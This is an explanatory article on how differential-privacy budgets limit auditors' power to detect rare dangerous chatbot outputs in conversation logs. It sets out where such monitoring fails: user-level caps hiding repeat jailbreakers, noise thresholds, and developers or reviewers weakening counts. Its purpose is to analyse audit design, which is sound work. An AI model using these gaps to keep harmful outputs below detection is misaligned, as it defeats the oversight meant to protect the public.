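# How differential privacy budgets limit auditors' power to detect rare dangerous model behaviors

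## What a privacy budget is and why an audit might have one

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data, or one record, barely changes the chance of any particular result in the released statistics. Organisations usually provide this guarantee by adding random noise to an answer before they release it, as the US Census Bureau and several large technology companies already do. Researchers have more recently proposed differential privacy for audits of AI systems, where noise that hides one person's conversation also hides a dangerous event that occurred in only one conversation.

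Suppose an outside auditor wants to know whether a deployed chatbot has ever given a user working instructions for a nerve agent. The auditor would need to search the log, the developer's stored record of real conversations between users and the model, because prompting the chatbot only shows what it might do. Each conversation in which the dangerous behavior occurred is an incident. A thorough search would find the incidents, but the auditor would also have to read many conversations about illnesses, divorces and debts. Some people already read such material. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked internal documents that humans read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats can include sensitive personal information. An outside audit would add more readers whom the users did not choose.

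The traditional way to protect people's privacy is to remove their names from the data, but this works badly. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in a "de-identified" medical database in 1997 by matching gender, zip code and birth date against public voter rolls. She later found that those three facts uniquely identify 87% of Americans. Conversations are probably even harder to de-identify, because people freely type identifying details into them.

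Under a privacy budget the auditor reads no conversations at all. The auditor asks for statistics ("how many conversations contain synthesis instructions?"), receives noisy answers, and works under a cap on how much all the answers together can reveal about any one person or conversation. No such audit is known to be running. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, call the use of differential privacy in AI harm audits "prospective", and they cite the 2020 US census as an operational analogue, not as an example. The case for these audits, and the case against them, therefore rests on mathematics and on experience with other kinds of data. (So-called privacy auditing is a different activity, which, as Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) explain in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, tests whether an algorithm delivers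 the privacy its designers claim for it.)

### The definition

Let M be a randomized procedure that takes a dataset and returns an answer. Two datasets D and D′ are neighboring if they are identical except that one of them contains one extra protected unit, such as a conversation. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighboring datasets and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

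The inequality has to hold in both directions, with D and D′ exchanged.

The original or "pure" version of differential privacy sets δ = 0. The factor e^ε is then about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and roughly 22,000 at ε = 10. This factor limits what an observer can learn, even one who already knows every other record in the log. Someone who starts out 50% sure that a certain conversation is in the log can become at most 73% sure after seeing an answer with ε = 1, and at most 99.995% sure with ε = 10.

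The other parameter, δ, loosens the privacy guarantee, and setting it too high is dangerous. Near and Darais give the example of a procedure that picks one person at random from a dataset of n people and publishes that person's data without any noise. It meets the definition once δ exceeds 1/n. For a log of a million conversations, even δ = 0.00001 would allow the developer to publish ten random conversations word for word. A sensible δ is therefore far below one divided by the number of protected units.

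Near and Darais report a consensus that ε values up to 1 give strong protection in most cases, and add that many real deployments have used values between 1 and 20. Experiments have not always found meaningful privacy at the upper end of that range, though much depends on the situation. NIST issued the final guidelines in March 2025 with more precise language, but still warned in its announcement that there is "no simple answer" to balancing privacy against usefulness.

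Definitions of "neighboring" also vary, which matters when comparing values of ε. *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses* (Canonne, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) compares datasets of equal size that differ in one entry. Swapping an entry amounts to one removal and one addition, so a mechanism that guarantees ε for adding or removing a record may guarantee only 2ε for swapping one.

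The word "budget" is used because each new answer from the same data leaks a little more information. In the simplest accounting these losses add up, so ten answers at ε = 0.1 each use a total of 1. In Burnat and Davidson's model, the data controller, the regulator or the audit agreement sets the total allowed, and the auditor decides only how to use it. Once it is used up, the auditor cannot query the data again.

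### One conversation or one person

The guarantee a privacy budget gives depends on what counts as one protected unit, which can be a single conversation (record level) or everything one person contributed (user level). Near and Darais think this choice matters more in many ways than the value of ε. They give the example of a customer who buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes that a coffee stand sells in October. A record-level guarantee hides any one of those purchases, but not the fact that somebody bought hundreds.

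This favors the user level for ordinary users. Someone who talks to a chatbot about the same illness every night for a year has little protection if the guarantee covers each night separately. Near and Darais therefore recommend the user level as the default.

User-level privacy can make an auditor's job harder. Suppose one user extracted dangerous help in forty separate conversations. At the record level, these count as forty records, which may well show through the noise. At the user level, they count as a single unit, and the guarantee requires a log with that user to look much like a log without them. The usual technique makes detection harder still because it caps each user's contribution at k conversations, drops the rest, and scales up the noise in proportion to k. With a cap of five, at most five of the forty incidents would remain, under five times the noise.

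Intermediate choices include a cap that resets every day or month, but a monthly cap doesn't protect what a person does every month. In practice, "user" tends to mean "account", so a person with three accounts counts as three users unless the developer can link them.

### Who adds the noise

In the central model, a trusted party holds the raw data, computes the true total and adds noise once, to the result. In the local model, each participant randomizes their own record before sending it, so nobody has to be trusted with the raw data. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* explains that the total then includes every participant's noise, so only strong signals can be detected. Apple uses the local model to learn which emojis are popular, and gets useful results only for the most popular ones.

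Rare incidents are much harder to detect under local privacy than popular emojis. The standard local method is randomized response, which gives each record its true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite label otherwise. At ε = 1, each label is correct 73% of the time. In a log of a million conversations with no incidents, about 269,000 would be labeled "incident" by chance, and that number would typically vary by about 440 from one run to the next. If ten of the conversations were real incidents, the expected number would rise by fewer than five, so no analysis of the total could recover them.

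So a budgeted search for rare harms needs the central model or some cryptographic substitute for it. A chatbot's developer already holds the conversations in readable form, as the central model requires, but it is also the party under audit. If the developer could choose its own noise, it could return the same answer to every question, which would satisfy the definition of differential privacy but provide no information. Burnat and Davidson avoid this problem by assuming that a regulator or trusted audit service runs the noisy release itself or verifiably enforces it.

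### What the guarantee covers

When a company and an auditor negotiate access, privacy is only one of the interests at stake. Burnat and Davidson mention two interests that are already part of the debate, trade secrets and the privacy of the people whose data trained the system. A privacy budget on the log protects another group, the users in the log.

The audit's privacy budget doesn't protect the people in the training data. Their writing is in a different dataset, and adding noise to a count of conversations doesn't change how likely the model is to repeat something it memorized. The developer could train the model itself under differential privacy, but that would be a separate guarantee with its own ε. People whom users talk about are partly protected. Record-level privacy covers someone mentioned in a single conversation, but neither record-level nor user-level privacy covers someone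 whom hundreds of users discuss, because the information doesn't depend on any one conversation or user.

Differential privacy does not protect trade secrets. By design, it lets people learn general facts. In Near and Darais's invented example, a study finds that most people named Joe like pumpkin spice lattes. The finding holds with or without any particular Joe's data, and a reader may draw conclusions about all Joes from it. Similarly, if users often ask a chatbot for some forbidden kind of help and it complies with a third of those requests, a differentially private statistic will report nearly that rate. A company may have commercial reasons to keep the rate secret, but its users' differential privacy does not require it to.

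The guarantee also covers only the statistics the auditor receives. The noise added to them gives no protection if someone breaks into the server that stores the log, or if the developer separately publishes a few transcripts.

Within its limits, the guarantee protects every user equally, so the user who asked for the nerve agent has the same protection as the user who asked about a rash. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final guidelines, said in NIST's announcement that "Small groups in the data of any sort tend to stand out more", so they may need more noise. Three incidents in a log of millions would be one of these small groups.

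### Rarity, with and without noise

Rare events are hard to find even with no privacy protection at all. If a fraction p of conversations are incidents and an auditor reads n conversations chosen at random, the chance of meeting at least one incident is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behavior occurs once in 100,000 conversations, an auditor who reads 10,000 has about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. Reading 100,000 raises the chance to 63%, and reaching 95% takes roughly 300,000. At that rate, a service that handled ten million conversations a day would produce a hundred incidents daily.

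The same formula can be used to find which rates an auditor can rule out after a clean sample. Setting the chance of seeing nothing, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n. With n clean conversations, the auditor can therefore rule out rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Drug-safety researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. A clean sample of 300,000 conversations limits the overall rate to 1 in 100,000, but if only 3,000 of them were in Swahili, the limit for Swahili speakers is 1 in 1,000.

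The rule also assumes that the auditor recognizes every incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool medical studies, advises that when a study reports zero events, readers should first ask how thorough its detection methods were. If the auditor's screening software misses half of all incidents, the limit doubles to 6/n.

An auditor who finds an incident by reading conversations can be sure it happened, but a noisy count can be high even when the log contains no incidents. A test based on noisy counts therefore has to be judged by two probabilities. The false alarm rate is the probability of a positive result when the behavior is absent, and power is the probability of a positive result when it is present. Both are needed because a test that is always positive has perfect power but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

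Differential privacy ties the two together. Compare a log with no incidents to the same log with one incident added. At the record level these are neighboring datasets, so the definition applies directly, with "the test reports the behavior" as the set S:

power ≤ e^ε · (false alarm rate) + δ

Suppose the auditor accepts a 5% false alarm rate and δ is negligible. At ε = 1, the power to detect a single incident is at most 13.6%. At ε = 0.1, it is at most 5.5%, barely better than ignoring the log and raising an alarm at random one time in twenty. No statistical test can exceed these limits, because they follow from the definition of differential privacy and not from any particular way of adding noise. Differential privacy is so closely tied to hypothesis testing that *An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) introduces the whole subject that way.

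More data helps, but privacy increases the amount needed proportionally more for rare events than for common ones. Canonne and colleagues worked out how many samples a private test needs, up to constant factors. To tell whether a coin leans slightly towards heads or slightly towards tails, with a lean of size α, the test needs on the order of 1/α² + 1/(αε) flips. For α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 flips plus 1,000 for privacy, an increase of about 10%. Telling a behavior that never happens from one that happens at rate α takes on the order of 1/α samples without privacy and 1/(αε) with it. For a rate of one in 100,000 and ε = 0.1, privacy raises the requirement from around a hundred thousand conversations to around a million.

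## One noisy count over a conversation log

In the simplest audit under a privacy budget, the auditor asks how many conversations in the log contain a given behavior. Software labels each conversation as an incident or not, a trusted party counts the incidents, and the auditor receives the total with random noise added. The numbers below are calculated for hypothetical audits. The first calculations assume that the software makes no mistakes and that the privacy guarantee covers single conversations (record-level privacy).

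The right amount of noise depends on how far one conversation can move the answer. *Differential Privacy* (2024), a textbook chapter, calls this distance the global sensitivity of the query. For a count it equals 1, because adding or removing a conversation changes the total by at most one, whether the log holds a thousand conversations or a billion. The usual method is to draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially:

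f(x) = (ε/2) · e^(−ε|x|)

To see why this gives the guarantee, suppose one log contains c incidents and a neighboring log contains c + 1. The likelihood of an answer r from the first log, divided by its likelihood from the second, is e^(−ε|r − c|) / e^(−ε|r − c − 1|). The distances from r to c and from r to c + 1 differ by at most 1, so this ratio and its inverse are both at most e^ε, as the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0 requires.

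On average the noise moves the answer by 1/ε, which is one incident at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 0.1. The noisy count can be negative, such as −3.7 incidents. The auditor can round it or replace it with zero without using more of the privacy budget, because a calculation on a released answer reveals nothing more about the log.

### Setting the alarm

The auditor can't treat every positive answer as a sign of trouble, since a log with no incidents produces one half the time. So the auditor picks a threshold t and raises an alarm only above it. In a log with no incidents the answer is pure noise, which exceeds t with probability ½e^(−εt). Setting this equal to a 5% false alarm rate gives

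t = ln(10)/ε ≈ 2.3/ε

Now suppose the log contains m incidents, with m above t. The auditor misses them only if the noise drags the answer down by more than m − t, which has probability ½e^(−ε(m − t)). For 95% power this probability must be 5% too, so m has to exceed the threshold by another 2.3/ε:

m = 2 · ln(10)/ε ≈ 4.6/ε

This is the minimum detectable count for a single question. It depends on ε and the two error rates, and on nothing else.

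| ε | Alarm threshold | Incidents for 95% power | Power to find a single incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 | 461 | 5.1% |
| 0.1 | 23 | 46 | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 8.2% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 36.9% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 90.8% |

Incidents come in whole numbers, so an auditor with ε = 1 needs five. With ε = 0.1, 23 incidents give the auditor a 50% chance of noticing anything. Whether this is acceptable depends on the behavior. Slightly wrong tax advice in 46 conversations does little harm, but working instructions for a nerve agent in that many would be a catastrophe that the audit was supposed to catch much earlier.

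A 5% false alarm rate may also be too generous. If an alarm leads to an investigation or a fine, a regulator might want false alarms in only one audit in a thousand. For a false alarm rate α and a miss rate β, both no larger than one half, the general formula is

m = [ln(1/(2α)) + ln(1/(2β))]/ε

Lowering the false alarm rate α from 5% to 0.1%, with β still at 5%, raises the minimum detectable count from 4.6/ε to about 8.5/ε, or 85 incidents at ε = 0.1. The count less than doubles for a fiftyfold drop in α because it grows only with the logarithm of 1/α.

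The noise falls below −2.3/ε only 5% of the time, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true count is no more than the noisy answer plus 2.3/ε. At ε = 0.1, an answer of zero therefore rules out more than 23 incidents at that confidence level. It doesn't rule out ten, so a developer who presented it as showing that no incidents occurred would be overstating the result.

### Why a cleverer test doesn't help

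There is a short proof that a different procedure wouldn't do much better than adding Laplace noise to a count and comparing the result to a threshold, even if it examined the wording or timing of the conversations before releasing anything.

Start from a log with no incidents and add m incidents one at a time. Each log in this chain is a neighbor of the one before it, so each step can multiply the probability of an alarm by at most e^ε. After m steps,

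power ≤ e^(mε) · (false alarm rate)

*Differential Privacy* proves this property, known as group privacy, by the same chain of intermediate datasets. Group privacy applies to every procedure that satisfies the definition with δ = 0, including one that reads every word in the log. Ten incidents at ε = 0.1 are as hard to find as one at ε = 1, because the bound depends only on mε.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) credits the single-record version of this limit to Wasserman and Zhou. The simple Laplace test reaches this limit because, beyond the threshold, the tail of the Laplace distribution shrinks by a factor of e^ε per unit. Adding one incident therefore multiplies the chance of an alarm by exactly e^ε.

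The group-privacy bound alone permits 95% power once e^(mε) reaches 19, which takes 2.9/ε incidents, compared with 4.6/ε for the Laplace test. But differential privacy also limits how quickly the probability of no alarm can fall, since each extra incident can shrink it by at most a factor of e^ε. A test that starts with a 5% chance of an alarm needs 2.3/ε incidents to raise that chance tenfold to 50%. It then needs another 2.3/ε to cut the chance of no alarm from 50% to 5%. The total is 4.6/ε, which matches the Laplace test to within one incident.

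Awan and Slavković (2018), in *Differentially Private Uniformly Most Powerful Tests for Binomial Data*, worked out the best possible test exactly. They searched over all private tests of a yes/no property, without assuming that the test adds noise to a count, and found the one with the highest power at every alternative. It turns out to depend only on the total number of "yes" records, as long as the records are interchangeable, and it amounts to adding a close relative of Laplace noise to that total. Their recursion, started from a 5% false alarm rate at ε = 1, gives these figures:

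| Incidents in the log (ε = 1) | Power of the best possible test | Power of the Laplace test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| 3 | 76.8% | 75.1% |
| 4 | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 96.6% |

Awan and Slavković define neighboring datasets by changing a record instead of adding one, but the count still moves by at most one, so the figures still apply. The gap between the two tests is tiny at ε = 1 and almost zero at ε = 0.1, but it grows at large ε. At ε = 4, the best test detects a single incident 98.3% of the time, compared with 90.8% for Laplace noise.

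Allowing a small δ changes little. Each step along the chain can then add δ to the alarm probability, and later steps multiply what earlier ones added. For 46 incidents at ε = 0.1, these additions total roughly 940δ, so a δ of one in a billion raises the power by at most about one in a million.

The only real remedy is a larger ε, and some official releases have used quite large values. According to the census paper, someone with the noisy counts behind the 2020 redistricting data could have tested whether one person's record had been altered with 74% power at a 5% false alarm rate. If an auditor could use a budget of that size on one count of incidents, with the same kind of bell-shaped noise, two incidents would trigger the alarm more than 99% of the time. But the Census Bureau divided its budget among millions of counts, and an auditor checking for several kinds of harm would have to divide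 theirs too.

### A count, not a rate

None of these formulas depends on the size of the log. Forty-six incidents are as detectable among a billion conversations as among a thousand, because the noise is scaled to hide the effect of a single conversation, which changes the count by at most one. The limit is therefore much less severe for a large service than it first appears. If a behavior occurs at a steady rate, the auditor can wait until the log is large enough to contain a detectable number of incidents.

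Suppose the model misbehaves in one conversation in a million. Without differential privacy, an auditor needs about 3 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident. At ε = 0.1, the log has to contain about 46 incidents, which takes about 46 million conversations, or about 48 million after allowing for chance variation in the number of incidents. At ε = 1, about 7 million conversations are enough.

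For a service with ten million conversations a day, these logs take about seven hours to fill without differential privacy, 17 hours at ε = 1 and nearly five days at ε = 0.1. Few regulators would object to a five-day wait. If only one conversation in a billion contains an incident, the same service needs 300 days without differential privacy and more than twelve years at ε = 0.1. The developer will have replaced the model many times by then.

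The sample size that Canonne and colleagues give for any private test, on the order of 1/(pε), scales in the same way. For yes/no data it comes from a more general formula, in which the required number of samples is of the order of

1/H² + 1/(ε · TV)

Both H² and TV measure how different the two hypotheses are. TV, the total variation distance, is the gap between the two rates, which is p here. H², the squared Hellinger distance, gives extra weight to differences near zero and is about p/2 when one of the rates is zero. The 1/H² term is the number of samples needed for ordinary sampling, and the other term is the number needed because of privacy. When ε is well below 1 and the behavior should never happen, the privacy term makes up most of the total.

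A factor of 1/ε is also about the most by which privacy can increase the number of samples a test needs. *Priv'IT* (Cai, Daskalakis and Kamath, 2017) proves this folklore result for any yes/no decision. The tester collects 10/ε separate datasets, runs the non-private test on each, and reports the result of one chosen at random. One time in five, the tester ignores the data and flips a coin, so that neither answer is ever too unlikely. Removing one record can change the result on only one dataset, and the tester picks that dataset with probability ε/10. So any decision that m samples can settle reliably has a private version that needs on the order of m/ε samples. Many statistical questions require a smaller increase, but looking for something that should never happen requires the full factor of 1/ε.

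More data helps only if it contains more incidents. If a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safeguards) worked ten times before the developer fixed it, adding a hundred million later conversations won't make those ten incidents easier to detect. Narrow questions also need larger logs. At ε = 0.1, an auditor who wants to know whether the behavior occurs in Swahili needs 46 incidents in Swahili. If Swahili makes up 1% of the log and the rate is the same in every language, the log has to be a hundred times larger than it would to detect the behavior across all languages.

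### The price of local noise

All this assumes the central model. In the local model, the cost of a rare behavior changes from bad to absurd.

With small ε, randomized response turns n conversations with incident rate p into a total that shifts by about npε/2 because of the incidents, while the randomly flipped labels alone make it vary by about √n/2. The shift divided by the variation is √n · pε. For 95% power at a 5% false alarm rate this ratio has to be about 3.3, so

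n ≈ 11/(ε²p²)

Halving the rate of the behavior therefore quadruples the number of conversations the auditor needs, whereas in the central model it only doubles that number. If the behavior occurs once in a million conversations and ε = 0.1, the auditor needs about 10¹⁵ conversations. A service with ten million conversations a day would take almost 300,000 years to collect that many, compared with five days to collect enough for the central model. At ε = 1, it would take about 2,700 years.

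Better local methods can't change the scaling. Pensia, Asadi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Local Differential Privacy and Communication Constraints* that for yes/no data with ε up to 1, the test needs on the order of 1/(ε² · TV²) samples, which is 1/(ε²p²) here. They also showed that at larger ε, the number of samples needed falls in proportion to e^ε until e^ε is about as large as H²/TV², after which local privacy no longer adds much to that number. For a one-in-a-million behavior, this happens when e^ε is around a million, or ε ≈ 14. One user's report could then shift an observer's odds about that user by a factor of a million, which would leave the user little privacy.

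### When the software flags harmless conversations

So far we have assumed that the software labels conversations perfectly. Real software makes mistakes, and when a behavior is rare, even excellent software produces far more false flags than true ones.

A flagger that catches every incident might also flag one harmless conversation in 10,000. In the log of 46 million conversations that was large enough at ε = 0.1, it would raise about 4,600 false flags along with the 46 true ones. The number of false flags typically varies by about 68 between logs of this size, compared with about 14 for the privacy noise. An auditor who knows the flagger's error rate can subtract the expected 4,600, but the remaining 46 is smaller than the chance variation, so the power of the test drops from about 95% to about 16%.

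To recover it, the auditor needs a log in which the true incidents exceed the chance variation by a factor of about 3.3. If N is the number of conversations,

N/1,000,000 ≈ 3.3 · √(N/10,000)

which gives N ≈ 1.1 billion. A log of that size contains around 1,100 incidents and 110,000 false flags, and the false flags vary by about 330. The privacy noise still varies by 14, so removing it altogether would barely help. The formula of Canonne and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. With a background of false flags at rate q, H² shrinks to about p²/(8q), so the sampling term comes to 800 million conversations and the privacy term to only 10 million. Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Private Identity Testing for High-Dimensional Distributions*, make the same point about tests for a slightly biased coin.

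A billion conversations may not be enough, because the calculation assumes the auditor knows the flagger's error rate almost exactly. The 1,100 incidents increase the number of flags by 1%. If the true error rate were 1.01 in 10,000 instead of 1.00, a log with no incidents would show the same increase, and the auditor could not tell the two apart however many more conversations the log contained. To measure the error rate accurately enough, the auditor would need about another billion conversations that someone had already confirmed as harmless. Error rates also drift as users take up new topics, which could happen after a popular television series about chemists, for example.

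Without a privacy budget the problem hardly exists. In a log of 3 million conversations the flagger would raise about 300 false flags and three true ones, and one person could read all of them in a few days. Differential privacy rules this out directly. Consider the event that the auditor receives the transcript of a particular flagged conversation. If that conversation weren't in the log, the event would have probability zero, so the definition requires

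Pr[auditor receives the transcript] ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ = δ

No choice of ε changes this, and a sensible δ is close to zero. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks" for this reason. It proposes releasing statistics about the unusual records instead of the records themselves, such as how many lie in a given region of the data or which regions contain the most. These statistics are of little help to an auditor who suspects that most of the unusual records are false flags.

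The trusted party can have a slower model or a human reviewer check each flagged conversation before it adds up the labels. One conversation still changes the count by at most one, so the guarantee to users stays the same. The check would have to be very accurate to bring the auditor back near the original calculation. If one false flag per million conversations remained, a log of 46 million would contain about 46 false flags, with a standard deviation of about seven, half that of the privacy noise. But the evidence would depend on the judgment of reviewers whose work the auditor can't inspect, which is a serious weakness if they work for the developer. A lenient reviewer could reduce the count to almost nothing, and the auditor would see only the low count.

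### When a few accounts cause most of the incidents

The other assumption was that the guarantee protects single conversations. If it instead protects everything a person contributed, as the NIST guidelines recommend by default, what matters is how many accounts have incidents. Someone who discovers a working jailbreak has good reason to reuse it, so there could be far more incidents than accounts behind them.

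The group-privacy argument carries over with accounts in place of conversations. If all the incidents come from a accounts, then

power ≤ e^(aε) · (false alarm rate)

Suppose ten accounts each extract dangerous help a thousand times. With record-level privacy at ε = 0.1, the 10,000 incidents are far above the alarm threshold of 23. With user-level privacy at the same ε, the power is at most 13.6%, however many incidents those ten accounts produce. The auditor needs incidents in about 46 accounts for 95% power, so even 45,000 incidents spread evenly across 45 accounts would leave the power slightly below 95%.

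No cap on each account's contribution avoids this problem. With a cap of five, the ten accounts contribute 50 incidents to the count and the noise has scale 50. Raising the cap to 1,000 lets them contribute all 10,000 incidents but also raises the noise scale to 10,000, so the power is 13.6% in both cases.

The cap does matter when incidents are spread across many accounts. Suppose a hundred accounts have one incident each, again at ε = 0.1. With a cap of one incident per account, the power is over 99.9%. A cap of five multiplies the noise by five without raising the count, since no account has more than one incident, and the power falls to about 37%. An auditor under user-level privacy should therefore count the accounts with at least one incident, which is the same as using a cap of one.

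The order of the steps is just as important. If the system looks for incidents first and caps them afterwards, every account with an incident still counts. If it first picks a few conversations per account at random, it can discard the incidents before looking for them. For a heavy user with 1,000 conversations, ten of them incidents, picking five has only about a 5% chance of including any. *DPSQL+* (2026), a software library for private database queries, reduces a related kind of waste. It limits how many rows each user can add to a total, and applies the limit both before and after it drops groups that are too small to report, so that users don't use up their allowance on groups that never appear in the results.

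General-purpose systems often choose the cap with typical users in mind. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), a paper on measuring online advertising, describes the trade-off: a small cap biases the result by removing many records, while a large cap keeps them but adds a lot of noise. Its system counts each person's contributions every day and sets the cap at a chosen percentile of those counts, which it estimates privately. This suits ad clicks, where losing part of a few people's activity does little harm. In a search for dangerous behavior, those few people's records may be the ones the auditor needs to find. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) warns that capping cuts off the tail of the data, "where it may be most anomalous or interesting".

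If the system treats each account as a separate user, user-level privacy does less to hide a person who uses several accounts. At ε = 0.1, an attacker who spreads incidents over fifty accounts is likely to trigger the alarm, while one who causes the same number from a single account will almost certainly go unnoticed. Linking the fifty accounts would give that person the full protection of the guarantee and hide the incidents again. It would also require the developer to hold more identifying information about everybody. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* points out that capping each person's contribution correctly means keeping identifiers the data holder could otherwise have deleted.

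## One budget divided among many kinds of harm

Besides nerve agents, a chatbot auditor has to look for other poisons, explosives, malware and encouragement of suicide. A detailed list could easily reach 1,000 kinds of harm. Suppose the auditor wants a verdict on each kind from the same log, with a total budget of ε = 1. As in the single count, a trusted party adds the noise, the labeling software makes no mistakes, and the privacy guarantee covers single conversations.

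The first difficulty has nothing to do with privacy. If each category had a 5% false alarm rate, a log with no incidents would set off about 50 alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, the auditor can allow each category a chance of 5% divided by 1,000, or 0.005%. With Laplace noise of scale b, this raises the alarm threshold from 2.3b to ln(10,000) · b, or about 9.2b. Reaching 95% power takes another 2.3b, as before, so the minimum detectable count is

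m ≈ 11.5 · b

The rest depends on b, and b depends on how many labels one conversation can have.

### One label per conversation

Suppose the software gives each conversation at most one harm label. Adding a conversation to the log then raises at most one count by 1 and leaves the other 999 unchanged. The likelihoods of those 999 answers are the same with and without the conversation, so they cancel, and the one remaining ratio is at most e^ε. Every count can therefore use the whole budget, a rule called parallel composition. Here it gives b = 1 and a minimum detectable count of 12 incidents, compared with five for a single question at ε = 1, and the entire increase comes from the stricter false alarm rate.

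A single conversation can involve several kinds of harm, as when a user asks for malware and then for an email that tricks people into opening it. A compromise is to allow up to s labels per conversation. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, points out that Laplace noise can be scaled to the total change one record can make across all the answers, which here is s. With at most three labels, b = 3 and the auditor needs 35 incidents. If the software keeps the three most serious labels and drops the rest, the cap mostly affects the mild categories.

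None of this applies to user-level privacy, because one account can have conversations in hundreds of categories even if each conversation has a single label. To detect 12 offending accounts per category, the system would have to count each account in only one category.

### Any number of labels

Without a cap, the guarantee has to cover a conversation that carries all 1,000 labels, however unlikely that is. If each answer has its own independent noise, the likelihood of the whole set of answers is the product of the separate likelihoods. The ratio between neighboring logs is then at most

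e^(ε₁) · e^(ε₂) · … · e^(ε₁₀₀₀) = e^(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε₁₀₀₀)

Under basic composition, the categories' budgets add up, so splitting ε = 1 equally among 1,000 categories leaves 0.001 for each. Then b = 1,000, and the minimum detectable count is about 11,500 incidents. If each harm occurs once in a million conversations, a service with ten million conversations a day produces 12 incidents of each kind in little more than a day but takes over three years to produce 11,500.

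Steinke shows that when δ = 0, adding up the budgets does not overstate the danger to users. If a conversation carries every label and all 1,000 noisy answers land above the true counts, the likelihood ratio is exactly e. The probability of this is about 1 in 10³⁰¹, and a guarantee with a small δ can ignore events that unlikely.

### Why Gaussian noise helps

The logarithm of the likelihood ratio, called the privacy loss, measures how strong an answer is as evidence that a particular conversation is in the log. The losses from independent answers add up, but they partly cancel because some answers are evidence for the conversation being there and others are evidence against it. Basic composition leaves out this cancellation because it uses the worst-case loss for every answer.

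The calculation is cleanest for Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ. A count that changes by 1 then has a privacy loss that is itself Gaussian, with mean 1/(2σ²) and standard deviation 1/σ. Over k counts the mean is k/(2σ²), but the standard deviation is only √k/σ. Write μ for √k/σ, and Q(x) for the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. The exact relation between ε and δ is

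δ = Q(ε/μ − μ/2) − e^ε · Q(ε/μ + μ/2)

For k = 1,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the solution is σ ≈ 134. That makes μ about 0.236, and the formula gives Q(4.12) − e · Q(4.36), or roughly 0.000019 − 0.000018.

Gaussian noise exceeds 3.89 standard deviations with probability 0.005% and 1.64 standard deviations with probability 5%. The minimum detectable count is therefore

m ≈ (3.89 + 1.64) · 134 ≈ 740

A simpler formula in the same chapter gives σ ≈ 169 and a minimum of about 940 incidents. Both formulas give users the promised guarantee, but the simpler one adds about a quarter more noise than necessary. An audit agreement that states ε and δ without naming the accounting method leaves the choice of formula open, and a developer could reasonably call the noisier option cautious.

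| 1,000 categories, total ε = 1 | Noise on each count | Alarm threshold | Incidents for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one label, Laplace | scale 1 | 9.2 | 12 |
| At most three labels, Laplace | scale 3 | 28 | 35 |
| Any labels, Gaussian, exact formula, δ = 10⁻⁶ | st. dev. 134 | 520 | 740 |
| Any labels, Gaussian, simpler formula, δ = 10⁻⁶ | st. dev. 169 | 660 | 940 |
| Any labels, Laplace, δ = 10⁻⁶ | scale 169 | 1,560 | 1,950 |
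| Any labels, Laplace, equal split, δ = 0 | scale 1,000 | 9,200 | 11,500 |

The fifth row uses advanced composition, which applies the same cancellation argument to Laplace noise. It does worse than Gaussian noise mainly because the Laplace distribution has heavier tails, and a false alarm rate of 0.005% puts the threshold far out in those tails.

The Gaussian figures use δ = 10⁻⁶, which is too large for a log of ten million conversations. For a log that size, δ should be far below 10⁻⁷. At δ = 10⁻⁹, the exact formula gives about 960 incidents instead of 740. Gaussian noise is worth using only when labels overlap a lot. With a cap of four labels or fewer, Laplace noise does better and needs no δ.

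An auditor could also divide the budget unequally. Under basic composition, giving half of it to the ten gravest harms would lower the minimum detectable number of incidents for each from 11,500 to 230, and raise it to about 22,800 for each of the other 990. Steinke describes such choices as value judgments, but an auditor must also consider how a developer who knows the split might respond.

### Paying mainly for the alarms

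If the model behaves well, most of the 1,000 counts are zero or close to it, and the auditor spends nearly the whole budget confirming this. The sparse vector technique avoids most of that expense by charging mainly for the questions whose answers exceed a threshold. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, give a version that suits counts:

1. The trusted party fixes a number c of alarms after which it will stop, and divides the budget into ε₁ and ε₂.
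2. It adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε₁ to the alarm threshold, once, and keeps the result secret.
3. For each category in turn, it adds fresh Laplace noise of scale c/ε₂ to the count and compares the sum with the noisy threshold.
4. It tells the auditor only "above" or "below", and stops after the c-th "above".

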